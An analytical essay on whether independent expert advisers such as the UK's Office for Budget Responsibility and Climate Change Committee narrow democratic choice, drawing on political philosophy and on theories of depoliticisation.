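# Democratic legitimacy objections and political backlash against expert advisory bodies

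## What independent advisers may and may not do

An independent advisory body is a public body of experts that publishes analysis or recommendations, free from ministers' direction, and leaves the decision to someone else. Governments use them for budgets, climate policy and emergencies. Two British examples are the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the UK's official economic and fiscal forecasts, and the Climate Change Committee (CCC), which advises on how fast the country should cut its greenhouse gas emissions. Critics of both, some of whom want to abolish them, argue that unelected experts now narrow the choices open to voters.

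That complaint is about democratic legitimacy. A decision is legitimate in this sense when citizens have reason to accept it because of how it was made and who answers for it. On the usual view, even people who hate a tax rise have reason to accept it, because voters elected the MPs who passed it and can remove them. Critics fear what they call technocracy, which is rule, or decisive influence, by unelected people who hold their posts for their expertise. Neither the OBR nor the CCC rules anything, so the word fits either of them only if that body's influence is decisive.

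### A scale of powers

Unelected bodies differ a great deal in what the law lets them do. The table runs from the weakest power to the strongest.

| Power | British example | What ministers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish analysis | National Audit Office, on whether departments spend money well | Act on the findings or leave them |
| Recommend, with a duty on ministers to comply or explain | Climate Change Committee, on carbon budgets | Choose differently and publish their reasons |
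| Produce the official forecast | Office for Budget Responsibility | Set the policies and the targets, and dispute the forecast before Parliament |
| Take the decision | Bank of England, on interest rates | Set the inflation target, but not the rate |

"Comply or explain" requires the government to follow published advice or give public reasons for not doing so. The government still makes the decision, but it breaks the law if it rejects the advice without explaining why. Only the Bank of England's power counts as delegation, which means handing the decision itself to an unelected body.

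The order of the two middle rows is debatable. The CCC recommends a number for ministers to put into law, while the OBR is not allowed to make recommendations. But the OBR's forecast replaces one that ministers used to issue in their own name, and the chancellor has to base the Budget on it. Only two other national institutions, in Belgium and the Netherlands, produce their government's official fiscal forecasts, as the House of Commons Treasury Committee noted in *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). Many other countries' fiscal watchdogs publish an alternative to the official forecast, which puts them in the top row of the table.

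### The Office for Budget Responsibility

The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gives the OBR one main duty, to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances. As part of this duty, the OBR forecasts the economy and the public finances five years ahead at least twice each financial year. Once a year it judges whether the chancellor has met, or is likely to meet, the government's fiscal rules, which are limits on borrowing and debt. It also reports every year on the accuracy of its past forecasts and on longer-term risks, and states whether it agrees with the government's estimate of what each new tax or spending measure will cost or raise.

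The chancellor sets the fiscal rules, and the OBR assesses whether the government meets them. The Treasury writes the rules into a document that takes effect only when the Commons has approved it. The current version is HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility Autumn 2025* (2026). Its central rule requires the current budget, roughly revenue minus day-to-day spending, to be in surplus in 2029–30. A second rule requires debt to be falling as a share of the economy by the same year, and a third caps part of the welfare bill. Successive chancellors have rewritten such rules. A chancellor can also suspend them in an emergency, after asking the OBR how severe the shock is, but must then justify the suspension to Parliament.

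The OBR must take government policy relevant to its work as given and may not consider what any alternative would achieve. Robert Chote, its first full-time chair, explains in *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?* (2024) that it therefore cannot examine opposition parties' proposals, make policy recommendations or comment on the merits of individual measures. These limits keep it out of election campaigns. They also mean that voters cannot get an official assessment of a rival plan from the OBR, and that all its forecasts and projections assume the sitting government's policies.

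Within those limits the law protects the OBR well. It has "complete discretion" in how it performs its duty. The Treasury may issue guidance on matters such as timing, but not on forecasting methods, and departments must give the OBR the information it reasonably needs. The chancellor appoints the chair and two other members who lead it, but the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, must consent to every appointment and dismissal. George Osborne, the chancellor who included this veto, told the committee he wanted "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body". The committee has since said that his argument might apply to other independent bodies whose chairs the government appoints.

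MPs can veto a nominee, but they cannot choose one or make a chancellor nominate someone quickly. The OBR's chair resigned in December 2025 after outsiders gained early access to a Budget forecast, and the Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor. The two remaining members ran the organisation until the committee approved Jonathan Haskel in July 2026.

Parliament added one further power in 2024, the "fiscal lock". Before ministers announce measures costed at 1% of GDP or more in any forecast year, the Treasury must ask the OBR for a forecast that takes account of them. If it fails to ask, the OBR must alert the Treasury Committee and publish a costing on its own initiative. Temporary emergency measures are exempt. Despite its name, the lock guarantees only a report and does not stop a chancellor from going ahead.

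### The Climate Change Committee

A carbon budget is a legal cap on UK greenhouse gas emissions over five years. Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, the CCC (which the Act calls by its older name, the Committee on Climate Change) advises the secretary of state on the level of each budget. It also advises on how far the country should meet the budget by cutting its own emissions rather than using carbon credits, and on which parts of the economy offer the best opportunities for cuts. It must publish its reasons.

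Before putting a carbon budget to Parliament, the secretary of state must take the CCC's advice into account. If the proposed level differs from the one the CCC recommended, section 9 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* requires the secretary of state to publish the reasons. This comply-or-explain rule applies only to the level of the budget, not to the CCC's views on which sectors should cut emissions, what people should eat or how often they should fly.

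The CCC's other regular task is to report each year to Parliament and the devolved legislatures on whether the country is likely to meet its carbon budgets and its 2050 net-zero target. The report is normally due by the end of June and the government's response by 15 October. The response must address the points the CCC raises, but ministers are free to reject any of them and often do. *Factcheck* (2025), an explainer from the climate news site Carbon Brief, cites diets and airport expansion as areas where governments have ignored the CCC's advice.

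Ministers have more control over the CCC than over the OBR. They may direct how the CCC carries out its functions, but not the content of its advice or reports. They also decide the size of its grants, whereas the Treasury has committed to giving the OBR a budget that always covers at least the next three years.

Some of the legal force that people attribute to the CCC comes from duties that the same Act places on ministers, who must meet the 2050 target and the carbon budgets and prepare policies capable of doing so. The High Court ruled the government's plans unlawful in July 2022 because they lacked published detail, and ruled against the revised plan in May 2024. The duty at issue was the government's own, and it would exist even if the committee had never commented on the plans. The Act also leaves the choice of policies to ministers.

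### Why governments create such bodies

A politician who sets up an independent adviser is inviting public contradiction, so there had better be something in it for the politician.

One benefit is credibility with the people who lend to the government. Chote describes the OBR as one of more than 50 independent fiscal institutions around the world, and traces them to two habits that economists see in governments. They borrow more on average than they should, and they spend the proceeds of temporary booms, "either cynically or because they fool themselves" about how healthy the economy is. Lenders can see these habits too. A finance ministry has an interest in predicting strong growth, and therefore falling debt, while an outside forecaster has less of an interest in doing so. The OBR's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2011) with the Treasury and two other departments accordingly calls for the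 OBR to be independent and expert "and perceived as such", since a forecast that lenders distrust does little to reassure them. Chote gives no figure for how much this reduces the government's borrowing costs. He says the "apparent success" of independent central banks stirred interest in copying them.

The second benefit is that annual public reports make it harder for ministers to drop a long-term policy quietly. A government that wants emissions to fall until 2050 depends on ministers whom nobody has yet elected. Carbon budgets are due 12 years in advance, which is longer than two full parliaments. The Climate Change Committee reported that it recommended emissions 87% below their 1990 level for the seventh budget, covering 2038 to 2042, in February 2025, and that Parliament passed that budget into law in June 2026. A company deciding whether to build a factory or a power line wants some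 assurance that the policy will still be in place when construction ends. The minister who signed the foreword to the UK government's *Government Response to the first annual Progress Report* gave a similar reason, that the reports would keep the country "on track" through a change lasting decades. The reports cannot prevent an open reversal, because a later Parliament can repeal the Act, as the Conservative leader has promised to do.

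Handing the forecast to an independent body also frees ministers from the suspicion that they have skewed it, provided they don't then interfere. Before the OBR existed, Treasury forecasts were formally the chancellor's own, so an optimistic one could look political even when officials had produced it honestly. In the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), its leaders state that no minister, political adviser or official pressed them to change any analysis or conclusion that year. This is the OBR's own account, but its leaders say the same was true in previous years, and Parliament would surely notice if the assurance disappeared.

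Ministers may also appoint independent advisers to avoid blame. When Chote was thinking of applying for the job in 2010, he consulted two former Treasury officials. One urged him to apply. The other advised against it, saying the job was probably a ruse by the chancellor to dodge responsibility for a misguided fiscal strategy. The same arrangement can protect ministers from both suspicion and blame, so we cannot tell from the wording of a statute which they wanted to avoid.

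### Legal power and practical influence

Most of the dispute over expert advisers concerns the difference between legal power and practical influence. Legal power is what the law allows a body to make others do. Practical influence is how much others change what they do because of what the body publishes.

The OBR and the CCC have little legal power. The OBR can require departments to give it information, and the CCC can oblige ministers to reply, but neither can raise taxes, ban boilers or stop a Budget. HM Treasury has adopted the OBR's forecasts as the official ones, but it keeps its own economists and reserves the right to disagree with a forecast, provided the government explains why to Parliament.

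Independent advisers can change what a government must do without proposing any policy. In an invented example, the rules require a surplus in 2029–30 and the OBR forecasts one of £10 billion, a margin known as the chancellor's "headroom". The three unelected people responsible for the forecast then conclude that output per worker will grow more slowly than they had thought, and the lower tax receipts take £15 billion off the forecast. The chancellor is now £5 billion short and must raise taxes, cut spending, ask the Commons to approve a new rule, or admit to missing the old one.

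In November 2025 the OBR lowered its forecast of underlying productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%, but its higher forecasts for inflation and wages pushed expected tax receipts back up. After also counting higher spending, it forecast only modestly worse public finances before the effects of new policies.

Chancellors do respond to such movements, sometimes to very small ones. In Parallel Parliament's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a record of a Commons debate, an MP quotes the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, on policy "often fine-tuned according to the central point estimate of a highly uncertain forecast". The same passage attributes this to a system that encourages governments to run with as little headroom as possible. A chancellor with £50 billion to spare could ignore the £15 billion in the example, so chancellors are partly responsible for the forecast's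 influence because they choose how much headroom to keep.

This kind of influence predates the OBR. In 1969, when the Treasury still produced the forecasts, Sir Alec Cairncross, the head of the Government Economic Service, argued that "an official forecast becomes in the act of publication a plan", because it implies that the government is content with what the forecast shows. Chote quotes him to explain why chancellors were wary of publishing forecasts. If Cairncross was right, some of the influence that critics attribute to unelected forecasters would come with any official forecast, whoever wrote it.

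The Climate Change Committee's influence varies more from one decision to another. Ministers can dismiss its advice on airports in a paragraph of their annual response. If they set a different carbon budget from the one it recommends, they must publish their reasons, which MPs, campaigners and journalists can compare with the committee's. That is politically riskier, but ministers are still free to do it.

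Ministers and Parliament have a legal power over the advisers that the advisers do not have over them. Until 2026 the OBR had to assess performance against the fiscal rules with every forecast. In its *Draft Charter for Budget Responsibility Autumn 2025* (2026), the government cited advice from the International Monetary Fund in support of its proposal to cut this to once a year, and Parliament changed the law. The OBR's March 2026 forecast therefore included no formal assessment against the rules. The change required a clause in a finance bill and an ordinary majority. Abolishing either body would require an Act of Parliament, which also needs only an ordinary majority.

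## The argument that unelected experts narrow democratic choice

Critics of the OBR and the CCC seldom set out their case step by step. Put in order, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People whom voters can remove should settle contested value questions.
2. Expert advice contains value judgements.
3. Such advice constrains governments in practice, even when the law leaves them free.
4. Voters cannot remove the advisers.
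5. So the advice illegitimately narrows the choices open to voters.

A value judgement here is a choice that evidence alone cannot settle, such as how much risk is acceptable or whose losses matter more.

All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false. Suppose a committee of engineers makes a value judgement about which bridges to inspect first, then finds that one of them is about to collapse. Its advice contains a value judgement, and ministers have little choice but to close the bridge, but the state of the bridge is what constrains them. Critics therefore have to show not only that experts have values and that governments listen to them, but also that the experts' value judgements are contested and themselves narrow ministers' options.

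### Who should settle questions of value?

Democracies routinely depart from the first premise, even though it sounds like a definition of democracy. In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, the political philosopher Pettit (2004) gives the best reason for doing so. Even public-spirited politicians want to win the next election, and some decisions directly affect their chances. A party that draws constituency boundaries, for example, can draw them to win more seats. Many countries therefore give the job to a commission, which has to justify its decisions under strict guidelines that all sides have accepted. Parliament keeps what Pettit calls "hands-off control", meaning that it has final authority over the commission but does not draw the boundaries itself.

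Pettit would extend this to criminal sentencing. Even if a lenient system works well, someone it spared prison will eventually commit a horrific crime, and a politician can win votes by making enough noise about it. His example is the 1988 American presidential election. George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a crime committed by a prisoner on furlough, although the state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere. Pettit wants parliaments to appoint a commission, representing both experts and the public, to set sentencing guidelines and judge changes by their overall costs and benefits.

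Pettit concedes that giving power to a board is undemocratic if democracy exists to express the people's collective will, because that power is taken from their representatives. He prefers the view that democracy exists to make governments act on reasons that citizens, after debate, jointly recognise as relevant. In his view, elections are good at finding policies that those reasons support but worse at stopping policies that serve only a majority or a well-connected few, so citizens also need courts, ombudsmen and arm's-length boards.

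Pettit admits that people who agree on which considerations matter often disagree about how much each one matters. Almost everyone thinks, for example, that sentencing should take account of both public safety and the cost of prisons. Pettit says that shared considerations may then favour a procedure for settling the matter, such as a vote among representatives, an impartial committee or even a lottery, but this does not tell us which questions should go to the committee. His argument is strongest where politicians would be judging their own case, as when a chancellor forecasts the results of their own Budget. It is weaker for the pace of emissions cuts, where ministers may well be short-sighted but people also disagree in good faith about how much to give up now for the benefit of people later.

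Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, complains in *Unelected Power* (2018) that "too much government power lies in unelected hands". *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, his article in The Regulatory Review, summarises his remedy. He argues that expertise cannot be the reason for handing over a decision, because experts could simply publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. The better reason, in his view, is commitment, because officials who do not need to be popular this year can stick to a goal that the public wants over many years. Their professional reputation also suffers if they miss it.

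Tucker sets strict conditions for delegating power to independent agencies. The legislature must set a clear objective that outsiders can monitor, after a public debate that shows wide agreement on the goal. The agencies must not make big choices about basic values or who gains and who loses. Low inflation meets these conditions, since nobody seriously campaigns for high and volatile inflation, but Tucker thinks opinion on environmental policy is too divided for it to qualify.

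Tucker therefore accepts the first premise for the questions that matter most. But he proposes published advice as an alternative to delegation, so a body that only advises already addresses his main concern. His conditions would apply to the CCC only if its recommendations had in effect become decisions. The committee would then struggle to meet them, because the Conservative leader's promise to repeal the Climate Change Act shows that the parties no longer agree on the goal.

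The philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that knowing better than others does not give someone the right to rule them. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them. His reply to such people is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Defenders of experts sometimes argue that ministers should do as experts say because experts know best, which Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to anyone's political authority, so that authority needs some other justification.

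Estlund argues that that justification must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He excludes unreasonable views because requiring everyone's agreement would give a veto to people who believe their race should rule the others. But a reasonable person can still doubt that the supposed experts are the right ones. In the online magazine Cato Unbound in 2006, Estlund wrote that some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists govern better, and that this is enough to defeat the claim that everyone must accept economists' decisions because economists made them. He adds in *Why Not Epistocracy?* that a highly educated group may also share biases of class or race that cancel out the benefits of its education.

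He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds the jailer even when the jury is wrong, because trials tend to reach the right answer and reasonable people can accept the procedure. He thinks elections and parliaments do better than a coin toss and are the most reliable procedure that all reasonable people can accept.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's view does not block every argument for rule by experts. *Authority and Expertise* reaches a conclusion similar to Estlund's by a different route. It argues that an expert's authority has to make up for other people's unreliability, and that it fails if obeying the expert brings back much the same problem. For example, someone who cannot judge an economic policy may be no better at judging which economist to obey.

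None of this is an objection to giving advice. Neither the OBR nor the CCC claims authority over anyone, and Estlund's point applies only to those of their supporters who think a minister acts undemocratically by rejecting expert advice. Ministers have the right to reject it, though they may be foolish to do so.

### How value judgements enter the evidence

Many scientists would say that the second premise confuses advice with science. Experts, they would say, report the facts, and values come in only when someone decides what to do about them. The philosopher Rudner (1953) gave the classic argument against this view in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should want to be much surer that a drug does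 not contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". For example, a scientist who tests at the conventional 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of announcing an effect if there is none. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but, with the same data, misses more real effects. The data do not determine the right balance between the two errors.

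Three years later, the philosopher Jeffrey gave the strongest reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should state how probable each hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. He used the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. How sure the scientist must be that it is safe depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis does not include that information.

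Jeffrey's example of a skater on a frozen lake shows how experts and ministers would divide the work of making a decision. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, which is an 80% probability that it will hold. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the expected value of trying the ice is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the skater should go. If the soaking is instead five times as bad as the skating is good, the expected value is 0.8 − (0.2 × 5) = −0.2, and the skater should stay on the bank. In general, acting is worthwhile when the probability of being right exceeds L / (L + G), where L is the loss from being wrong and G is the gain from being right. The expert supplies the probability, and the skater or minister supplies L and G.

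If advisers could always work like this, the objection would lose its second premise. Rudner had already replied that a scientist who announces a probability of 80% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 80%. He was right, but this alone does not help the critics much, because it rarely matters to a minister whether the true figure is 79% or 81%.

Heather Douglas, another philosopher, found a more serious problem, which is that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) examines studies of whether dioxins, a family of pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory rats. Regulators relied heavily on one that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists re-examined its slides of rat livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request.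 The three readings produced different tumour counts. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some slides, so they voted and counted four votes as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation because of the 1990 reading.

Pathologists had to decide how to classify the borderline slides. Calling them all cancerous makes dioxins look more dangerous and may burden industry with needless rules, while calling them all harmless may expose the public to more dioxin than is safe. The usual precaution of hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists could not fully work, because high doses visibly damaged the liver.

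Scientists also had to judge what the counts meant. Rats on the lowest dose had no significantly higher rate of tumours than undosed rats, which some scientists took as evidence of a safe threshold. But there were only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect one extra cancer per hundred rats. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of just 200 rats. A minister who receives a single estimate of the cancer risk cannot see these choices, and so cannot reverse them.

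Jeffrey's successors have tried to defend his position by having advisers make weaker claims. When the evidence does not support a probability, advisers can publish a range or a conditional statement of the form "if you assume this, then that follows". The philosopher Gregor Betz cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, as an example. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the IPCC still has to translate its findings for the people who use them. Advisers must decide which caveats a busy minister needs to hear, and mistakes in that decision also have consequences.

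I find the most persuasive position in between.

 

*Making Uncertainties Explicit* holds that advisers can achieve Jeffrey's ideal when their choice of method adds little uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate what they publish. Some advice, such as a count of homes below sea level, meets those conditions, but long-range forecasts often don't. The second premise is therefore true of much expert advice, but a critic still has to identify the judgement in each case and show that a different one would have changed the result.

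### When published reasons constrain a government

Neither the OBR nor the CCC can stop ministers adopting a policy, so the third premise has to be about practical influence. Some of that influence is harmless, as when a minister reads a report, finds it convincing and drops a bad plan. A minister who is unconvinced may still drop the plan because she cannot think of a defence that MPs would accept. She has then been constrained, but it is hard to see what voters have lost.

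Expert advisory bodies may even have given citizens more control over government. Pettit compares citizens to newspaper editors, who influence writers without changing most of their articles, because writers anticipate what the editor will reject. Citizens have the same "inhibitory control" over a government that is wary of provoking protest. Few citizens can check a fiscal forecast or an emissions plan, but a published expert report gives them evidence to cite when they protest.

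This defence assumes that people weigh the experts' reasons, but often they read only that an independent watchdog has condemned the plan. Douglas observes that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so those statements have effects even when the scientists are wrong. A minister with a good answer to the experts may still give way because she expects nobody to listen to it. In that case, the experts' standing constrains her much more than their reasons do.

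Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, proposes a division of labour in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012). Citizens choose the aims of their society, while politicians and experts work out how to achieve them. Citizens can then remain in charge without having to learn macroeconomics.

Inductive risk complicates this division. Choosing the means often involves choosing which mistakes to risk, and citizens who agree on a goal may disagree about that choice. The division also works better when each party can consult experts who share its aims. Britain's arrangement for budgets is unequal in this respect, because the OBR is allowed to examine the government's policies but not the opposition's.

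Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to any arrangement that demands "blind deference", meaning that it expects citizens to obey political decisions they can neither control nor bring into line with their considered views. Rule by experts is one of the "shortcuts" she rejects. As *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* summarises her case, experts who decide alone skip the work of justifying policies to the people who must comply with them. Their policies may be correct, but public opinion does not change, and the gap between the two grows.

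Christiano replied in *The Possibility of Democratic Participation* that modern societies divide their work so finely that citizens are often quite ignorant of politics, and that they disagree in good faith about all but the most abstract principles. If self-government required every citizen to understand and endorse every policy, no country would have it. Lafont answers in *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020) that avoiding blind deference is only a minimal condition of self-government. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont also separates political deference from reflective and informational deference. The distinction is useful because citizens give up much less when they take an expert's word for a fact than when they have to obey the expert's decision.

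On either philosopher's view, the CCC's comply-or-explain rule looks better than obeying the experts without explanation, because citizens can compare the minister's reasons with the experts'. But the law requires ministers to explain themselves only when they depart from the advice. A minister who accepts it can say little more than that the experts recommended it, in which case both the minister and the citizens are deferring to the experts.

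The third premise holds to different degrees for the two British bodies. Ministers have repeatedly ignored the CCC's advice on diets and airports and stayed in office, so its influence there is modest. The OBR's forecast is harder to ignore because governments have chosen to adopt it as the official one. A chancellor may still disagree with it, but must then explain to Parliament why it is wrong.

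### Can voters remove the advisers?

Voters do not elect the members of either body. One reply to the fourth premise is that Parliament can repeal the statute that provides for each one, so voters who want to abolish a body can elect a party that promises to do so.

Pettit's example of an editor helps to explain why the power to repeal a body's statute matters even when nobody uses it. An editor who could have stopped an article shares responsibility for it, even if she never changed a word. Pettit calls this "virtual control". By the same reasoning, MPs who could repeal the statute but choose not to are partly responsible for what the body does, and voters can hold them to account.

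Critics can fairly answer that repeal is a poor way to contest a single judgement. A voter who objects to one assumption about future growth has to find a party that shares the objection, accept the rest of its manifesto, and lose the whole institution to change that assumption. Repeal may also hurt a government politically, whatever its merits, because a government that abolishes its forecaster just after an unwelcome forecast will look as if it has something to hide, even if the forecast was poorly made.

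But voters can't remove a single minister without voting on everything else either, and they had no vote on the Treasury officials who made the forecasts before 2010. Parliament can also change the OBR without abolishing it. MPs on the Treasury Committee can veto the people who lead it, and Parliament has already changed how often the OBR assesses the fiscal rules. The fourth premise is therefore true only in the sense that voters cannot remove advisers quickly, or separately from other things. That is a small defect if the advisers mostly report facts, but a much more serious one if their own values are deciding policy.

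### Two governments and one sea wall

A thought experiment shows how to tell the difference. In an invented country, an independent committee of engineers advises the government on a coastal town's old sea wall. One party wins an election by promising to spend almost nothing on the wall, but raises it by a metre after reading the committee's advice. At the next election, voters replace it with a party that promised to raise the wall by two metres. The new government stops the work, asks the committee again, gets the same advice, and also settles on one metre.

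A voter could reasonably ask what the elections were for. The answer depends on why the committee recommended a metre.

Perhaps only one size of wall was feasible. Surveys show that the sea would flood the town every winter with a smaller wall, and that the ground would collapse under a larger one. Both parties want to keep the town dry, so both build the only wall that would do it. Their manifestos promised things that were impossible. The committee narrowed the choice only by identifying what would work, and sacking the engineers would not make the other options workable.

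Or perhaps politicians had made a rule. Several years earlier, parliament passed a law requiring the wall to withstand any flood with at least a one-in-200 chance of happening in a given year. The engineers calculate that this takes a metre. A one-in-50 standard would take 40 centimetres, and a one-in-1,000 standard would take two metres. Each government could have asked parliament to change the standard to suit its promise, and neither did. Voters have good reason to complain, but their complaint is against politicians whom they can remove. The engineers only did the arithmetic. (If the engineers had also proposed the one-in-200 standard, we would need to know whether parliament saw the alternatives before it voted.)

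Suppose instead that there is no such rule and the facts are unclear. The evidence on future sea levels could justify raising the wall by anywhere from 40 centimetres to two metres. The engineers think flooding a town is much worse than wasting concrete, but that two metres would cost too much, so they recommend one metre. They publish only that figure and describe it as what the science requires. Neither government can see that the figure depends on a judgment about risk and cost, and each fears bad press if it overrules the committee. The engineers' own view of what safety is worth therefore prevails over the views of voters who would have accepted more risk for lower taxes and those who would have paid more for greater safety.

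Only this last version fully supports the objection, because people whom voters cannot easily remove made a contested value judgement that fixed the policy. Even here, a modest reform would remove most of the problem. The engineers could publish the cost and remaining flood risk at each height and let ministers choose, or ministers could tell the engineers in advance how much risk to allow for.

We can tell which version we are in by imagining one change at a time. The advisers' judgement mattered if an equally competent committee with a different attitude to risk would have recommended a different wall. The politicians' rule mattered if a different legal standard would have changed the recommendation. If neither change would have made a difference, the facts alone determined the recommendation.

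Real cases usually combine facts, political choices and expert judgement. When a lower productivity forecast removes a chancellor's headroom under a borrowing rule, the weak growth of recent years is a fact, but the chancellor chose the rule and the amount of headroom, and the forecasters had to judge how far the weakness would continue. A chancellor who then raises taxes may find it convenient to mention only the forecast.

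## Depoliticisation: what it means and whether advisers cause it

Political scientists use "depoliticisation" to mean moving an issue, or the appearance of responsibility for it, away from elected politicians or out of public argument. A chancellor who raises taxes and mentions only the forecast is one example. Researchers have used the word for several different things. Ministers can give up a power and still be blamed for how others use it. They can also avoid blame for decisions they still control, and the public can stop arguing about a decision that ministers still make openly in Parliament. An adviser might contribute to one of these without contributing to the others.

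### Control without blame

The political economist Peter Burnham started the British debate with *New Labour and the Politics of Depoliticisation* (2001). He defined depoliticisation as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". His main example was the Labour government of 1997, which gave the Bank of England control of interest rates within days of taking office. The chancellor still set the inflation target and appointed some of the people who decided the rate, but homeowners whose mortgage payments rose could now blame the Bank instead of him.

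Burnham, who writes in the Marxist tradition, thought governments depoliticised policy mainly to impose discipline on wages and public spending. Ministers in the 1970s had bargained over pay directly and had taken the blame when the bargains failed. He counted outside checks on policy as part of the same strategy, because they help ministers present their choices as sound management. On that reading, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is a depoliticising device even though it makes no policy decisions.

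Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller, in *Depoliticisation: Principles, Tactics and Tools* (2006), divided depoliticisation into three tactics. In the institutional tactic, ministers give a task to an arm's-length body. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, for example, judges which treatments are worth their cost to the health service, so a patient who is refused a drug has reason to blame the institute before the minister.

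Governments using the rule-based tactic adopt a rule and present later decisions as applications of it. In 1990 Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which obliged it to keep the pound within a band against other currencies. Ministers could then describe high interest rates as a requirement of membership. This worked until September 1992, when investors forced the pound out of the mechanism and voters still blamed the government.

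In preference-shaping, ministers try to persuade people that there is nothing to decide, which requires no new body or rule. Tony Blair did this in 2005 when he said of globalisation that "you might as well debate whether autumn should follow summer".

The OBR and the CCC fit the institutional tactic only loosely, because they take no decisions. They are closer to the rule-based tactic, since they check whether governments are keeping to their rules and targets. But their checks also make a broken rule harder to hide, so a government that only wanted to avoid blame would be unlikely to want them.

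### Out of public argument

Burnham, Flinders and Buller wrote mostly about what governments do. Colin Hay widened the subject in *Why We Hate Politics* (2007). For Hay, an issue is political when people have a real collective choice about it and can deliberate over that choice. He placed issues in four areas: government, public life outside government, private life, and a "realm of necessity" where nobody can do anything. Depoliticisation moves an issue away from government and towards necessity.

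Home heating can be depoliticised to different degrees. A minister who gives boiler standards to a regulator moves the issue one step out of politics. One who calls heating a matter for each household's conscience moves it further, and one who says that world gas prices leave Britain no choice moves it all the way out. Issues can also move in the other direction, often because of experts. A warming climate would once have been seen as fate, but scientists traced it to greenhouse gases, which made it something governments could affect and people could therefore argue about.

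Hay worried that voters have little reason to take an interest in politicians who keep saying that they have no choice, or that the public cannot trust people like them with important decisions.

Building on Hay, Matt Wood and Matthew Flinders named three forms of depoliticisation in *Rethinking Depoliticisation* (2014). In the governmental form, an issue moves from ministers to an arm's-length body. In the societal form, it drops out of public debate and becomes a matter for individuals. In the discursive form, people talk about it as if it had only one possible answer.

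Critics of advisory bodies tend to conflate different forms of depoliticisation. A statute can prove the governmental form, since it shows who has which job. Proving the discursive form requires looking beyond the statute at whether people said less about the issue, or discussed it differently, after the experts arrived.

### The post-political critique

Some theorists make the much stronger claim that whole democracies have become "post-political". Chantal Mouffe argues in *On the Political* (2005) that politics always involves conflict between groups who want incompatible things, and that a healthy democracy lets them fight as adversaries who accept each other's right to exist. She thought the main parties of the centre-left and centre-right had converged so far that voters who rejected their shared programme could turn only to right-wing populists.

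The geographer Erik Swyngedouw applied a similar argument to climate change in *Apocalypse Forever?* (2010). He argued that politicians and campaigners describe a threat to all humanity, with carbon dioxide as the enemy. This puts everyone on the same side and leaves only a technical job for experts and carbon markets. People then stop asking who profits from the present economy, or what kind of economy they would like instead.

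This goes well beyond Burnham, because a parliament could take every decision itself and still be post-political if all its parties offered the same thing. Post-politics does not require expert advisers, but they supply much of its language. A carbon budget, for example, sets a number of tonnes without specifying whether the cuts will come from a farmer's herd or from somebody else's flights.

The depoliticisation claim is hard to disprove. If MPs agree on a carbon budget, a believer can say that consensus has suppressed the conflict, and if they argue about its size, the believer can say that they are only arguing about details. Mouffe's version does at least predict that the suppressed conflict will return in an angrier form.

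Caramani (2017), in *Will vs. Reason*, argues that populism shares an assumption with the technocracy it opposes. He treats both as rivals to party government, in which several parties put forward competing ideas of what is good for the country and answer for them at elections. Technocrats and populists both assume that society has a single general interest, which someone can identify without parties in between. Technocrats put responsible government first and ask voters to entrust authority to experts, who work out that interest by reason, while populists put responsiveness first and ask voters to entrust authority to leaders, who equate the general interest with the will of the people.

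By that standard the CCC is not technocratic, but a campaigner who says that ministers must simply obey it is, because that leaves parties no room to disagree. A critic who says that the people have spoken and the CCC is in their way also leaves parties no room to disagree.

### Three replies on behalf of advisers

Flinders and Buller suggested that "arena-shifting" might be a better name for much of what people call depoliticisation, because the politics carries on somewhere else. The fourth carbon budget is a good example. Opponents inside the government, including the Treasury, fought the CCC's recommendation. The budget became law in 2011 at the recommended level, on condition of a later review. In 2014 the CCC advised that there was no legal or economic basis for changing it, and it stayed. Meanwhile, ministers quietly dropped a further recommendation to tighten the second and third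 budgets. The politics continued throughout, but a voter would have needed to follow it closely to notice.

That last point limits the reply, because arenas differ in who can take part. Anyone can criticise a minister, but a dispute over carbon accounting is open mainly to people who understand the subject.

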